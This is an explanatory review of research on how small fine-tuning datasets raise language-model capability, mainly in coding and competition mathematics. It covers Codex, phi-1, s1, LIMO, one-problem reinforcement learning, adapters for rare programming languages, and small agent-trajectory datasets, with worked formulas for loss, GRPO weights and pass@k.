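# Large capability gains from small fine-tuning datasets: code, other narrow domains, and general-purpose training

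## What does it mean for a little data to cause a jump in capability?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers first train it on trillions of words from web pages, academic papers and software repositories, which can occupy a large computing cluster for weeks. Later stages, known as fine-tuning, use much less data and aim at particular skills, such as answering questions, solving mathematics problems or writing programs. Researchers have repeatedly found that a fine-tuning dataset that is tiny compared with the original training text can greatly raise a model's score in one domain, with programming the best-known case. A capability jump is a gain like this, one that is large relative to the data or computation that produced it.

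Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (*s1*, 2025) fine-tuned a model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on 1,000 worked problems. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 8 of 30 problems (26.7%) to 15 (50.0%). The training took 26 minutes on 16 processors.

### The stages of training

Before training, a program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are common words, fragments of words, punctuation marks and stretches of blank space. Token counts for different models are only roughly comparable, because different tokenizers can split the same text into different numbers of tokens. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) found that the tokenizer of GPT-3, OpenAI's general language model of 2020, used more tokens than necessary for program code, mostly because of indentation.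 Adding tokens for runs of spaces cut the number needed for the same code by about 30%.

In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) gives the quantity to maximise as the sum, over all positions t, of log P(x_t | x_0, …, x_{t−1}; θ), where the x's are tokens and θ stands for the parameters. The text supplies the correct next tokens, so nobody has to write answers.

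Few developers publish the sizes of all their training stages, but the Allen Institute for AI did so for its open model family, described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The next stage used 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge, and the one after that used another 50 or 100 billion, with many long documents. These stages produce the base model, which continues text and has not yet been fine-tuned. However, the Olmo team deliberately mixed instructions and worked reasoning into the 100-billion-token stage, so their base model has already been trained on some of the material that fine-tuning uses.

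Supervised fine-tuning trains a pretrained model on prompts paired with example answers. The model learns to predict each next token of the answer, as it did with text in pretraining, and developers usually compute the loss, the quantity that training minimises, only on the answer tokens. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) gives this loss as −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}), where x is the prompt and y is the example answer.

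Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs no example answers. The model writes its own attempts and an automatic check scores them. For mathematics, as *DéjàQ* (2026) explains, the check can compare the attempt with a known answer, and for code it can run a set of tests. The reward is typically 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for any other. A common algorithm, GRPO, compares a group of attempts at the same problem. As described in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), it subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the correct attempts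 more likely and the wrong ones less likely, while a penalty term keeps the model close to its starting point. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, the rewards provide no training signal. A model therefore has to solve a problem at least occasionally before this kind of training can help it with that problem.

### Loss and accuracy

Researchers measure a model in two ways, which can give conflicting results. Prediction loss is the average of −log p over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gives every correct token a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69. At one quarter it is 1.39, and at one it is zero. Task accuracy is the share of problems on which the final answer is right, so a nearly correct answer counts the same as any other wrong answer.

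Loss tends to change smoothly, and it can improve while accuracy stays flat. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models of many sizes on Python code, the loss on held-out code fell in proportion to N^−0.13, where N is the number of parameters, so each doubling of model size cut the loss by about 9%. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, looked at six tasks on which small models scored near chance and found that the loss was already improving at those sizes. Ettinger and colleagues used small trial models to choose their training data, but the accuracy of such models on hard tasks is mostly noise. They instead measured bits per byte, a form of loss equal to the negative log-probability of the correct answer divided by the answer's length in bytes.

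One measure can also get worse while the other improves. Kopiczko and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo base model on long worked solutions. They fixed the number of parameter updates at 51,200 and varied how many different examples those updates covered. With more passes over fewer examples, the loss on held-out solutions rose, normally a sign that a model has memorised its training set and become worse at everything else. Yet average accuracy on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions improved from 17.2% (one pass over 51,200 examples) to 38.5% (16 passes over 3,200).

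The held-out loss measures how well the model predicts the wording of somebody else's solution, and a model can get worse at that while its own solutions get better. Part of the gain in accuracy also comes from the model finishing more of its answers. Models trained for a single pass finished only 24% of their answers within the length limit, against nearly 89% after 32 passes, and an unfinished answer scores zero. Kopiczko and colleagues did not find a definite cause for the rest of the gain.

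### Counting successes with pass@k

The standard measure of accuracy for code is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A program counts as correct if it passes the problem's tests, however it is written. In HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems that Chen and colleagues wrote by hand, each problem has an average of 7.7 tests. Pass@k allows for more than one answer because a model picks its tokens partly at random, so it may fail a problem on one attempt and solve it on the next.

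Drawing exactly k answers per problem gives a noisy figure. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n, count the c answers that pass, and compute for each problem

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. They then average over the problems. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain no correct one.

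If two of five answers pass and k is 2, then C(3, 2) = 3 of the C(5, 2) = 10 possible pairs contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. Using the observed pass rate of 2/5 directly gives a lower estimate, 1 − (3/5)² = 0.64, because it allows the same failed answer to be drawn twice.

The longer formula is unbiased, meaning that it averages to the true value over many repetitions. If each answer independently passes with probability p, all k answers in a given group fail with probability (1−p)^k, so this is also the expected share of groups in which every answer fails. The shortcut is too low on average, by an amount that shrinks as n grows, so a laboratory could raise its reported score just by drawing more samples.

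The choice of k changes what pass@k measures. For one of the problems that Chen and colleagues print, a single answer from their largest model had a 0.005 probability of passing. With 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. A high pass@100 shows that the model can produce correct programs, though someone still needs the tests to identify them. Pass@1 shows how reliably the model produces them, and fine-tuning can raise it a great deal merely by making rare successes common.

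### Four ways to be small

A dataset can be small in its number of examples, its number of unique tokens, the total number of tokens processed over repeated passes, or the compute needed to train on it. Reports of capability jumps often give only the number of examples.

Kopiczko and colleagues separated these quantities. Models trained for 128 passes over 400 examples scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher, depending on the test, than models trained for one pass over 51,200 examples. The smaller set had 1/128 as many examples and roughly 1/128 as many unique tokens, but training on it took the same number of updates and processed about the same amount of text, so it used about as much compute. Repetition can therefore matter more than variety in this kind of fine-tuning.

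In the extreme case, the dataset is a single problem. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on one problem and its answer, and the model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. The model generated the rest of its training material itself. At every step, the batch held 128 copies of the problem and the model wrote eight answers to each, for a total of 1,024 attempts. A run of 2,000 steps comes to about two million attempts of up to 3,072 tokens each.

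| Training run | Distinct examples | Distinct tokens supplied | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kopiczko and colleagues, 128 passes | 400 | up to 4 million | up to 512 million |
| Kopiczko and colleagues, one pass | 51,200 | up to 512 million | up to 512 million |
| Wang and colleagues, 2,000 steps | 1 | one short problem | up to 6.3 billion |
| Code in pretraining, Ettinger and colleagues | 167 million documents | 137 billion | 409 billion |

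The last row is there for scale. Even in pretraining the Olmo team repeated their code about three times over on average.

By contrast, Muennighoff and colleagues used little computation as well as little data. Training on their 1,000 problems took 26 minutes on 16 processors, or about 7 processor-hours. Pretraining the Olmo model of the same size, 32 billion parameters, took around 980,000 hours on the same type of processor, about 140,000 times as much. But the 7 hours don't include the considerable work of building such a small dataset, which also relied on another model's ability. The team gathered 59,029 questions, had a Google model write a solution to each, and then filtered for quality, difficulty and variety. Choosing 1,000 at random instead gave much worse results.

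Fine-tuning datasets are not always small, either. Chen and colleagues used 100 billion tokens of Python in their main round of fine-tuning, as many as Olmo's base training used in its whole second stage.

### Two senses of "emergent"

Writers on this subject often call a new ability emergent, in at least two senses. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, traces definitions of emergence back to the philosopher George Henry Lewes in 1877 and reports that the one by Wei and colleagues is now the most used. It defines emergent abilities as those that small models lack and large ones have. For example, GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition stayed close to zero as the models grew, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. This sense concerns a model's size and the computation used to train it, and doesn't require fine-tuning.

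In the other sense, an ability is emergent if it appears after fine-tuning even though the fine-tuning data never showed it. Wang and colleagues found that training on a single geometry problem often improved algebra and number theory as well, and that their models used more self-checking words on new problems. An ability that is emergent in this sense can still have had plenty of support in pretraining. GPT-3, for example, could write simple programs though nobody had explicitly trained it to.

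The two senses can apply to the same experiment. Wei and colleagues describe earlier work that fine-tuned models on many tasks phrased as instructions and then tested them on tasks outside that set. The fine-tuning hurt models of 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at around 100 billion, so the new ability came from fine-tuning but appeared only in large enough models. Other researchers soon got the same behaviour from smaller models of a different design, which shows that the threshold was not fixed.

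### What the evidence has to answer

Fine-tuning may teach the model something it lacked, or it may elicit an ability the model already had from pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) studies this by estimating how short a program can be and still reach a given score when it has access to the model. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance, which is evidence for elicitation. But getting the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained could take megabytes or gigabytes. The developers' own later training cut this by several orders of magnitude, so it changed something substantial in the model.

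*Why does code show the effect so clearly?* The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) reports that HumanEval scores have risen from single digits to over 95%. Code made up only 6.9% of the tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining mix, against 76% for web pages, which casts doubt on the popular explanation that training data is full of code. Code also comes with automatic tests, so the gains could also reflect how easy progress is to measure or to reward, and we need evidence that can tell these explanations apart.

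Early results conflict on whether capability jumps from narrow training spread to other domains. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on one well-chosen mathematics problem improved performance in physics, chemistry and biology. Wang and colleagues found that training on one mathematics problem raised the score on a set of school science questions from 48.0% to 55.8%, while training on the full set of 1,209 problems that contained it lowered the score to 42.2%. If gains from narrow training reliably spread, a developer could hope to reach general ability by training on a few well-chosen domains. Otherwise, every domain will need its own data and its own way of checking answers, and many tasks people want done have no automatic check.

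## What happened when language models were fine-tuned on code?

The best-known example is Codex, which OpenAI published in 2021. GPT-3 could already write simple programs, and Chen and colleagues wanted to know how much better a GPT model would get at this if they trained it specifically on code.

### Codex and Codex-S

They measured this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. In each one, the model is given the first line of a Python function and its docstring, a short description of the function, and has to write the rest. One of the easy problems is to write a function that adds 1 to every number in a list. The team wrote new problems because GitHub, a website where programmers share code, already held solutions to many published exercises. For example, more than ten public repositories contained solutions to problems from the contest site Codeforces.

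A GPT model with 12 billion parameters solved none of the problems on a single attempt. The team collected Python files from 54 million public GitHub repositories and removed those that looked machine-generated or unusual, which left 159 gigabytes. They trained the GPT model on 100 billion tokens of this code. The resulting model, Codex, solved 28.8% of the problems. Even a version of Codex with 300 million parameters solved 13.2%. GPT-J, a general model with some code in its pretraining text, solved about 11%.

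Codex was fine-tuned on a large dataset, using about as much computation as the GPT model's original training. The team was surprised to find that starting from a pretrained model gave no better final results than starting from scratch, possibly because there was so much code to learn from, although the pretrained model did learn faster. Codex is therefore good evidence that a model can learn to program from a huge amount of code, but not that a small fine-tuning dataset can produce large gains.

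Chen and colleagues describe Codex as inefficient. Its training set held hundreds of millions of lines of code, far more than an experienced developer sees in a career, yet they expected a strong student to solve more of the problems than Codex after one introductory course. Codex was also weak at combining steps it could do separately. When the team built problems out of simple operations, such as converting text to lower case, each extra operation cut the success rate by a factor of two to three. On APPS, a harder problem set that mostly requires whole programs, the 12-billion-parameter Codex solved 4.1% of the introductory problems and 0.02% of the competition problems on a single attempt.

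The small dataset came afterwards. Much of the Python on GitHub consists of classes, scripts, configuration files and even stored data, and the team suspected that this mismatch was holding Codex back on HumanEval. They therefore put together about 50,000 problems that looked like the test:

- About 10,000 came from programming-contest and interview-preparation websites. These mostly exercise algorithms.
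- About 40,000 came from open-source projects with automatic tests. The team ran the tests, recorded what went into and came out of each function, and turned the records into new tests. These functions tend to be everyday building blocks, for which following the instructions matters more than clever algorithms.

Some of these problems were ambiguous or broken. To find them, the team had Codex attempt every problem 100 times, about five million programs in total, and discarded any problem it never solved. They also removed problems whose results changed between runs.

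Training on the remaining problems took fewer than 10 billion tokens, less than a tenth of the GitHub training. The new model, Codex-S, solved 37.7% of HumanEval, about 15 problems more than Codex. Across all model sizes, training on the curated problems raised scores by an average of 6.5 percentage points with one attempt per problem and 15.1 points with 100 attempts. Of the Codex results, this one fits the idea of a capability jump from little data, but the gain is smaller than the famous jump from 0% to 28.8% that came from the GitHub training.

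### phi-1

Two years later, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft (2023) got a larger improvement from a smaller dataset. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, they argued that ordinary code files are poor teaching material, since many depend on other files, do nothing interesting or hide the useful part in complicated code. They trained phi-1, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, on material closer to a textbook.

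The starting dataset had more than 35 billion tokens of public Python code and programming questions. GPT-4 rated about 100,000 samples for their educational value to a beginner, and a simple classifier trained on those ratings predicted the rest. Filtering by rating left about 6 billion tokens. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, then wrote just under a billion tokens of Python textbooks.

Pretraining ran for 24,000 steps, each with 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, for a total of about 50 billion tokens, or roughly eight passes over fewer than 7 billion unique tokens. The resulting base model solved 29% of HumanEval, about the same as the largest Codex, with a ninth of the parameters and half as many tokens of code training. Unlike Codex, it had no general pretraining and was trained on Python from the start.

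The fine-tuning data was about 880,000 short Python exercises with solutions, also generated by GPT-3.5, totaling about 180 million tokens. After fine-tuning on these, phi-1 solved 50.6% of HumanEval (83 problems). A smaller version with 350 million parameters gained even more, rising from 20% to 45%.

The fine-tuning ran for up to 6,000 steps of 256 sequences, so the model processed at most

6,000 × 256 × 2,048 ≈ 3.1 billion tokens,

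or about 17 passes over the exercises. This is about 6% of the 50 billion tokens it had processed before. The fine-tuning took 7 hours on eight processors, against almost four days for pretraining. By every measure it was a small addition, although it relied on the work of a much larger model. GPT-3.5 scored 47% on HumanEval, so phi-1 slightly overtook the model that had written its exercises.

Gunasekar and colleagues also reported gains on tasks that the exercises did not cover. The exercises were short and used only basic Python libraries, but the fine-tuned model, phi-1, got better at using Pygame, a library for games, and Tkinter, a library for windows and buttons. When asked for a program that moves a ball around the screen at random, phi-1 wrote code that updated and drew the ball correctly. The base model wrote valid Python that didn't follow the instructions. The 350-million-parameter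 model followed the logic after fine-tuning but called the wrong functions.

The team thought that fine-tuning might have helped the model reorganise what it had learned in pretraining. However, their evidence for gains of this kind is seven prompts they chose themselves, with no success rate over a larger set. In one of them, phi-1 gives a chat-style answer to a question about plots that is longer and clearer than the base model's. But its sample code calls "set_dpi" and "rotate" on a plot's axes, which have no such functions in the plotting library.

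A more systematic test used 50 unusual problems written by people who had not seen the exercises. GPT-4 graded the answers, and the average score was 37% for the base model and 52% for phi-1. This result and the team's checks for exercises that resembled HumanEval problems suggest that much of the improvement was real. But the new problems had the same format as HumanEval, so they don't show how far the improvement extended beyond short functions.

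Phi-1 still had weaknesses. It could write a three-layer neural network to a certain specification but failed when the prompt specified four layers, though it tended to succeed if that prompt also included the line "import torch". The team suspected that it handled long prompts poorly because the exercises had mostly short ones. The model also made counting and layout mistakes, such as adding a third text field to a window that should have had two.

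### What the curated datasets had in common

The curated problems for Codex-S and the exercises for phi-1 both had the same format as HumanEval, with a description of a function followed by its code. The two teams had different standards for data quality. The Codex-S team required every problem to have tests that some program could pass, while the phi-1 team wanted clear and varied exercises and accepted that GPT-3.5 often made errors in them.

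An experiment with Q, a programming language that banks use to analyse market data, shows how much form can matter. For *Technical Report: Full-Stack Fine-Tuning for the Q Programming Language* (2025), a team from Morgan Stanley and the company Prime Intellect produced checked Q solutions to 678 problems from LeetCode, a website for practising coding interviews. They used 542 of the problems for training and 136 for testing. Qwen-2.5 7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, solved none of the test problems before fine-tuning and 46% afterwards.

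Training on ordinary Q code helped much less. After the team trained the 7-billion-parameter model on about 1.5 million tokens of Q repositories and documentation, it solved at most 9 of the 136 problems. Adding this stage before the fine-tuning lowered the final score from 46.3% to 37.5%. Their best model, with 32 billion parameters, went through all the stages and reinforcement learning, and reached 59%. The best general model they tested, Claude Opus 4, scored below 30%.

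The Morgan Stanley team warn against overinterpreting this. People mostly use Q for database queries, while the LeetCode solutions look like Python translated into Q. The team had the impression that models trained only on the raw Q code often gave better answers to everyday questions about Q. Before this training, the 7-billion-parameter model could translate 75% of the Q solutions into correct Python, so the fine-tuning may have taught it to write Python-style programs in a notation it could partly read.

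*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) argues that a higher score on a few coding tests doesn't show whether a model has become better at programming or has only specialised in those tests. It recommends checking whether the improvement carries over to other kinds of coding task. The Codex-S and phi-1 results are open to this objection because their headline scores come from tests of writing short Python functions.

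Separate evidence indicates that data quality matters. In the phi-1 project, a model with 350 million parameters scored 12.2% on HumanEval when trained on unfiltered code, while one trained on filtered code scored 17.7% after less than half as much training. In *DataFlow* (2025), a model with 7 billion parameters averaged 45.4% over five coding scores after fine-tuning on 1,000 carefully prepared examples, compared with 42.1% for 1,000 random examples from an older dataset. Increasing the prepared set to 10,000 examples raised the average only to 46.2%, a gain about a quarter as large as the one from using better examples.

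Whether the exercises have to come last, in a separate stage, is less clear. In *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) trained a model of the same design as phi-1 on phi-1's data mixed with about 20 billion tokens of artificial text on common sense and general knowledge. Without separate fine-tuning, it scored 34.1% on HumanEval. A version that also used filtered web pages and trained for twice as long scored 41.4%. Both scored below phi-1's 50.6%, but only a fifth of their training was on phi-1's data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the final stage.

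### Small adapters and rare languages

More recent work has made the recipe cheaper. For *Exploring different approaches to customize language models for domain-specific text-to-code generation*, Freire, Andaló and Detlefsen (2026) had GPT-4o write about 21,000 exercises in each of three areas: general Python, the machine-learning library Scikit-learn and the image-processing library OpenCV. The three sets cost about $374 in total. Each has roughly 11 million tokens, a sixteenth as many as phi-1's exercises.

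The researchers fine-tuned two small code models, StarCoder-1B and DeepSeekCoder-1.3B, with LoRA. This method leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter. The adapters had 50 to 57 million parameters.

| Test | Number of problems | StarCoder-1B | DeepSeekCoder-1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Python (HumanEval) | 164 | 16.0% → 18.3% | 30.5% → 38.4% |
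| Scikit-learn | 152 | 13.2% → 20.4% | 32.9% → 33.9% |
| OpenCV | 10 | 0% → 20% | 20% → 50% |

The OpenCV test has only ten problems, so gains of 20 and 30 points mean that StarCoder solved two more problems than before and DeepSeekCoder three more. Scores on so few problems are unstable. Putting three worked examples in the prompt, with no training, took DeepSeekCoder from two correct answers to none. The gains of between 1 and 8 points on the two larger tests are more reliable.

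Prompting sometimes worked as well as fine-tuning. With three examples in the prompt, DeepSeekCoder scored 39.0% on HumanEval, slightly more than with the adapter. But on Scikit-learn, the same kind of prompt made both models worse, while the adapters improved them. Freire and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning was the most reliable of the methods they tried.

*FLeX* (2026) trained an adapter on even less data, the 974 short Python problems in MBPP. The adapter had about 12 million parameters, less than 0.2% as many as the 7-billion-parameter model it modified. The best of several configurations scored 40.1% on HumanEval, solving about three more problems than Meta's Python-specialised model, Code Llama-Python 7B, which scored 38.4%.

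Small datasets can help more with rare programming languages, because models start with so little ability in them. In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026) studied Gleam and MoonBit, two languages so new that models' training data had contained almost no code in them. They translated existing tests into both languages and tried several ways of training Qwen 2.5 Coder, an open code model with 32 billion parameters. In Python, the instruction-tuned version solved 90% of the HumanEval problems and 71% of a harder set.

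| Training | Gleam, HumanEval | Gleam, hard set | MoonBit, HumanEval | MoonBit, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | 0.4% | 11.0% | 0.9% |
| Fine-tuning on functions with descriptions | 24.7% | 3.0% | 34.7% | 10.9% |
| Further pretraining of the base model on whole files and documentation | 33.0% | 12.5% | 41.6% | 25.9% |
| Further pretraining, then adding instruction-following | 56.2% | 26.1% | 50.7% | 32.6% |

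The fine-tuning sets were small, with 3.6 million tokens for Gleam and 0.5 million for MoonBit. Fine-tuning on them helped a good deal on easy problems but much less on hard ones. Further pretraining could use whole files, which provided 28 million tokens for Gleam and 14 million for MoonBit.

The result in the last row of the table required no extra training. Giagnorio and colleagues subtracted the parameters of the original base model from those of its instruction-following version, then added the difference to the base model that had just learned the new language. For Gleam, this doubled the score on the hard set. The resulting model therefore combined new knowledge of the language with the developers' earlier instruction training.

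Raw code helped more here than in the Q experiment. One likely reason is that the Gleam and MoonBit collections were about ten to twenty times larger. Another is that the functions used for fine-tuning came from ordinary repositories, whereas the Q team trained and tested on problems from the same website.

Before training, most of the models' failures in both new languages were syntax errors, which break the basic rules of the language. After either kind of training, syntax errors caused fewer than a fifth of the failures, and the rest were mostly programs that did the wrong thing. A little data was enough to teach the models the syntax, but even the best version still scored far lower on hard problems than it did in Python.

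Small specialised models can also beat much larger general ones. In *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language*, Kier, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters to fill in missing pieces of code in Pharo, a language with about 2,000 public repositories on GitHub, compared with some 26 million for Python. They used 415 repositories for training and evaluation together. The specialised models were more accurate at this task than code models over 60 times their size. The task is easier than writing a whole program, but it is what programmers need from an autocomplete tool.

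### Coding ability in late 2026

The leading models have since surpassed Codex and phi-1 and now solve nearly all of the problems in HumanEval. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming tools, attributes most of the remaining errors to faults in the test. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the leading developers have stopped reporting HumanEval scores.

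They now report tests on longer jobs. SWE-bench, for instance, gives a model a real software project and a description of a problem, and the model has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. The best score was 1.96% when the benchmark came out in October 2023. About thirty months later, models had reached 95% on SWE-bench Verified, a successor to the original.

*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) lists developers' published scores for their newest models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gets 95% on SWE-bench Verified and 80% on the harder SWE-bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests multi-step software work, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scores 66.4%, compared with 57.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 57.4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Smaller models have also improved. Meta's Muse Glimmer, an open model with about 30 billion parameters, gets 76% on SWE-bench Verified.

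## Can a few hundred examples do the same for reasoning and software agents?

In 2025, two teams found that fine-tuning on about 1,000 worked solutions could raise a model's score in competition mathematics by 20 to 40 percentage points. Other teams then trained software agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by running commands, reading the results and choosing the next step, on similarly small datasets. The gains were also large, but mostly on tasks similar to the training examples, and larger datasets have produced larger gains.

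### Two small datasets for mathematics

Muennighoff and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions. They narrowed 59,029 problems down to 1,000, first removing those with technical faults, which left 51,581. They then removed every problem that this model or a 7-billion-parameter version of it could solve, which left 24,496. They took 384 of the final 1,000 from sources they trusted. For the rest, they repeatedly picked a subject at random and then a problem within it, favouring problems with long solutions.

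They also trained the same model on other selections from the same pool:

| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| 1,000 at random | 36.7% | 90.6% | 52.0% |
| 1,000 chosen only for variety | 26.7% | 91.2% | 54.6% |
| 1,000 chosen for quality, difficulty and variety | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| All 59,000 | 53.3% | 92.8% | 58.1% |

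On MATH500, training on 1,000 random examples gave most of the improvement, while careful selection mattered much more on AIME. Training on the whole pool took 394 processor-hours instead of 7, and the resulting model solved one more AIME problem than the model trained on the selected 1,000, a difference well within the noise of a 30-problem test. The comparison is fair because the small dataset is part of the large one and the same Google model wrote all the solutions.

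The solutions had to be complete, but they didn't have to be correct. A Claude model graded the 1,000 solutions and judged only 53.6% of them correct, and the team kept the wrong ones because they wanted to capture the process of reasoning. When the team cut training examples off at 4,096 tokens, 74% of the examples lost their endings, and the resulting model scored only 30.0% on AIME. It also wrote about 20,700 tokens per problem instead of 7,000, since it had seen few examples of reaching an answer and stopping.

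Which model writes the solutions can matter a great deal. A week after releasing their model, Muennighoff and colleagues kept the same 1,000 questions but replaced the Google model's solutions with ones from DeepSeek R1, a stronger open reasoning model. The score rose from 50.0% to 56.7% on AIME 2024 and from 26.7% to 50.0% on AIME 2025.

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same Qwen model on 817 problems chosen from tens of millions. They discarded problems that a small mathematics model could solve in a few attempts, then problems that stronger models solved too often, and sampled the rest for variety. The solutions came from people and several models, and the team selected ones that were well organised, explained the difficult steps and included checks of the work.

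The AIME 2024 score rose from 16.5% to 57.1%, and the average over ten tests rose from 49.9% to 72.8%. The starting AIME score is ten points lower than the one Muennighoff and colleagues reported for the same model, perhaps because Ye and colleagues averaged 16 attempts per problem instead of using one. Scores also rose on exams in Chinese, although the training set had no Chinese problems. On questions from China's postgraduate entrance exam, for example, the score rose from 48.2% to 73.4%.

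Three further experiments tested what made the dataset work:

- **Quality of solutions.** The team sorted solutions to 500 of the problems into five grades. Training on the best grade instead of the worst added about 15 points on AIME and 12 on MATH500.
- **Difficulty of problems.** Training on 500 past AIME problems instead of 500 easy ones added 16 points on AIME 2024, for a score of 51.5%. Some of this could come from the resemblance between training and test problems, but the harder set also gave the best score on MATH500.
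- **The starting model.** An older Qwen model of the same size and design scored only 10.0% on AIME after training on the same 817 examples. Ye and colleagues conclude that the newer model already had the mathematical knowledge from pretraining.

Ye and colleagues also compared their dataset with two much larger ones. Training on 114,000 examples from OpenThoughts gave 50.2% on AIME 2024, while training on 100,000 from NuminaMath gave 6.5%, less than the model scored before fine-tuning. Because the datasets also differed in their problems and solutions, the result mainly shows that a large amount of unsuitable data can do harm, not that having fewer examples is an advantage in itself.

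The comparison between 1,000 examples and a very large set of good ones is less clear. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 800,000 examples. Muennighoff and colleagues list its AIME 2024 score as 72.6% in one table and 58.3% in another. Their own model, trained on 1,000 solutions from R1, scored 56.7%. On AIME 2025 the two models scored almost the same, at 49.6% and 50.0%.

Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) survey the research that followed in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*. They report that fewer than 1,000 well-chosen examples are often enough, and that in one extreme case, ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved reasoning. However, they warn that most explanations of why particular datasets work rest on correlations. For example, hard problems tend to have long solutions, so a dataset selected for difficulty also contains more text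 and different patterns of reasoning. One study in the survey found that length mattered more than difficulty, and another found that solutions can be too long or too short. Several found that weak models struggle to learn from long solutions.

### How one problem can be enough

Wang and colleagues roughly doubled a small model's MATH500 score by using reinforcement learning on a single problem. The model answered the problem in groups of eight, and each answer was marked right or wrong. Each mark affects every token of an answer, and there can be thousands. Each update also changes the model slightly, so its next eight answers contain new mistakes and new routes to the solution. In supervised fine-tuning, repeating an example only means training on the same text again.

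As the model improves, training also shifts from reinforcing rare successes to suppressing rare mistakes. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) points out that eight attempts at a problem can give only nine results, from 0/8 to 8/8, and that a problem moves between them as the model changes. Under GRPO, the algorithm described earlier, a single correct answer among eight gets a weight of about +2.6 and each wrong one gets about −0.4. When seven of the eight are correct, each correct answer gets about +0.4 and the wrong one gets about −2.6.

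A group of answers is useful only if it contains both successes and failures. If each answer is independently correct with probability p, the share of useful groups is

1 − p⁸ − (1−p)⁸.

This is 99% when p is 0.5 and 15% when p is 0.98. Wang and colleagues used 128 groups at every step, so even a model that solved the problem 98% of the time would produce about 19 useful groups per step. A model that succeeded once in 1,000 attempts would produce about one. A single problem can therefore provide a signal for a long time, but this takes a great deal of computation.

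*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied this limit in a small artificial world where a model had to learn to switch tools after a failure. Whether reinforcement learning taught the new behaviour depended on the expected number of groups containing a success that used it. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on luck, so a single training run could mislead in either direction.

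Training on a single problem can help a model even if it doesn't learn the correct answer. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on six problems, one at a time, and rewarded it for confidence instead of correctness. The highest-reward answers were mostly wrong, but the model still went from wrong to right on two problems outside the training set. Two problems are very little evidence, but the result suggests that this kind of training can help by making a model settle more consistently on answers it already favours.

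Researchers disagree about whether more problems would be better. In *One Sample to Rule Them All*, a specially written problem that combined several subjects worked better than any single existing problem or larger datasets. *Resource-Efficient Reinforcement for Reasoning Large Language Models via Dynamic One-Shot Policy Refinement* (2026) found the reverse for a method it calls One-Shot RL. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 46.8% over six tests with this method and 54.1% with ordinary GRPO, and the one-shot training often stopped improving early. The paper attributes this to updates based on single responses. Wang and colleagues compared eight answers at a time, so their result doesn't directly conflict with this one.

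### Small datasets for agents

A training example for an agent is usually a trajectory, the full record of one attempt at a task. It includes the model's reasoning, its commands, their output and any comments from a user.

Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used 78 trajectories in *LIMI*, one for each task. Sixty of the tasks came from the work of professional developers and researchers. The other 18 came from several thousand that GPT-5 wrote from code changes in popular GitHub projects. Four doctoral students worked through every task with GPT-5, retrying each one until they succeeded.

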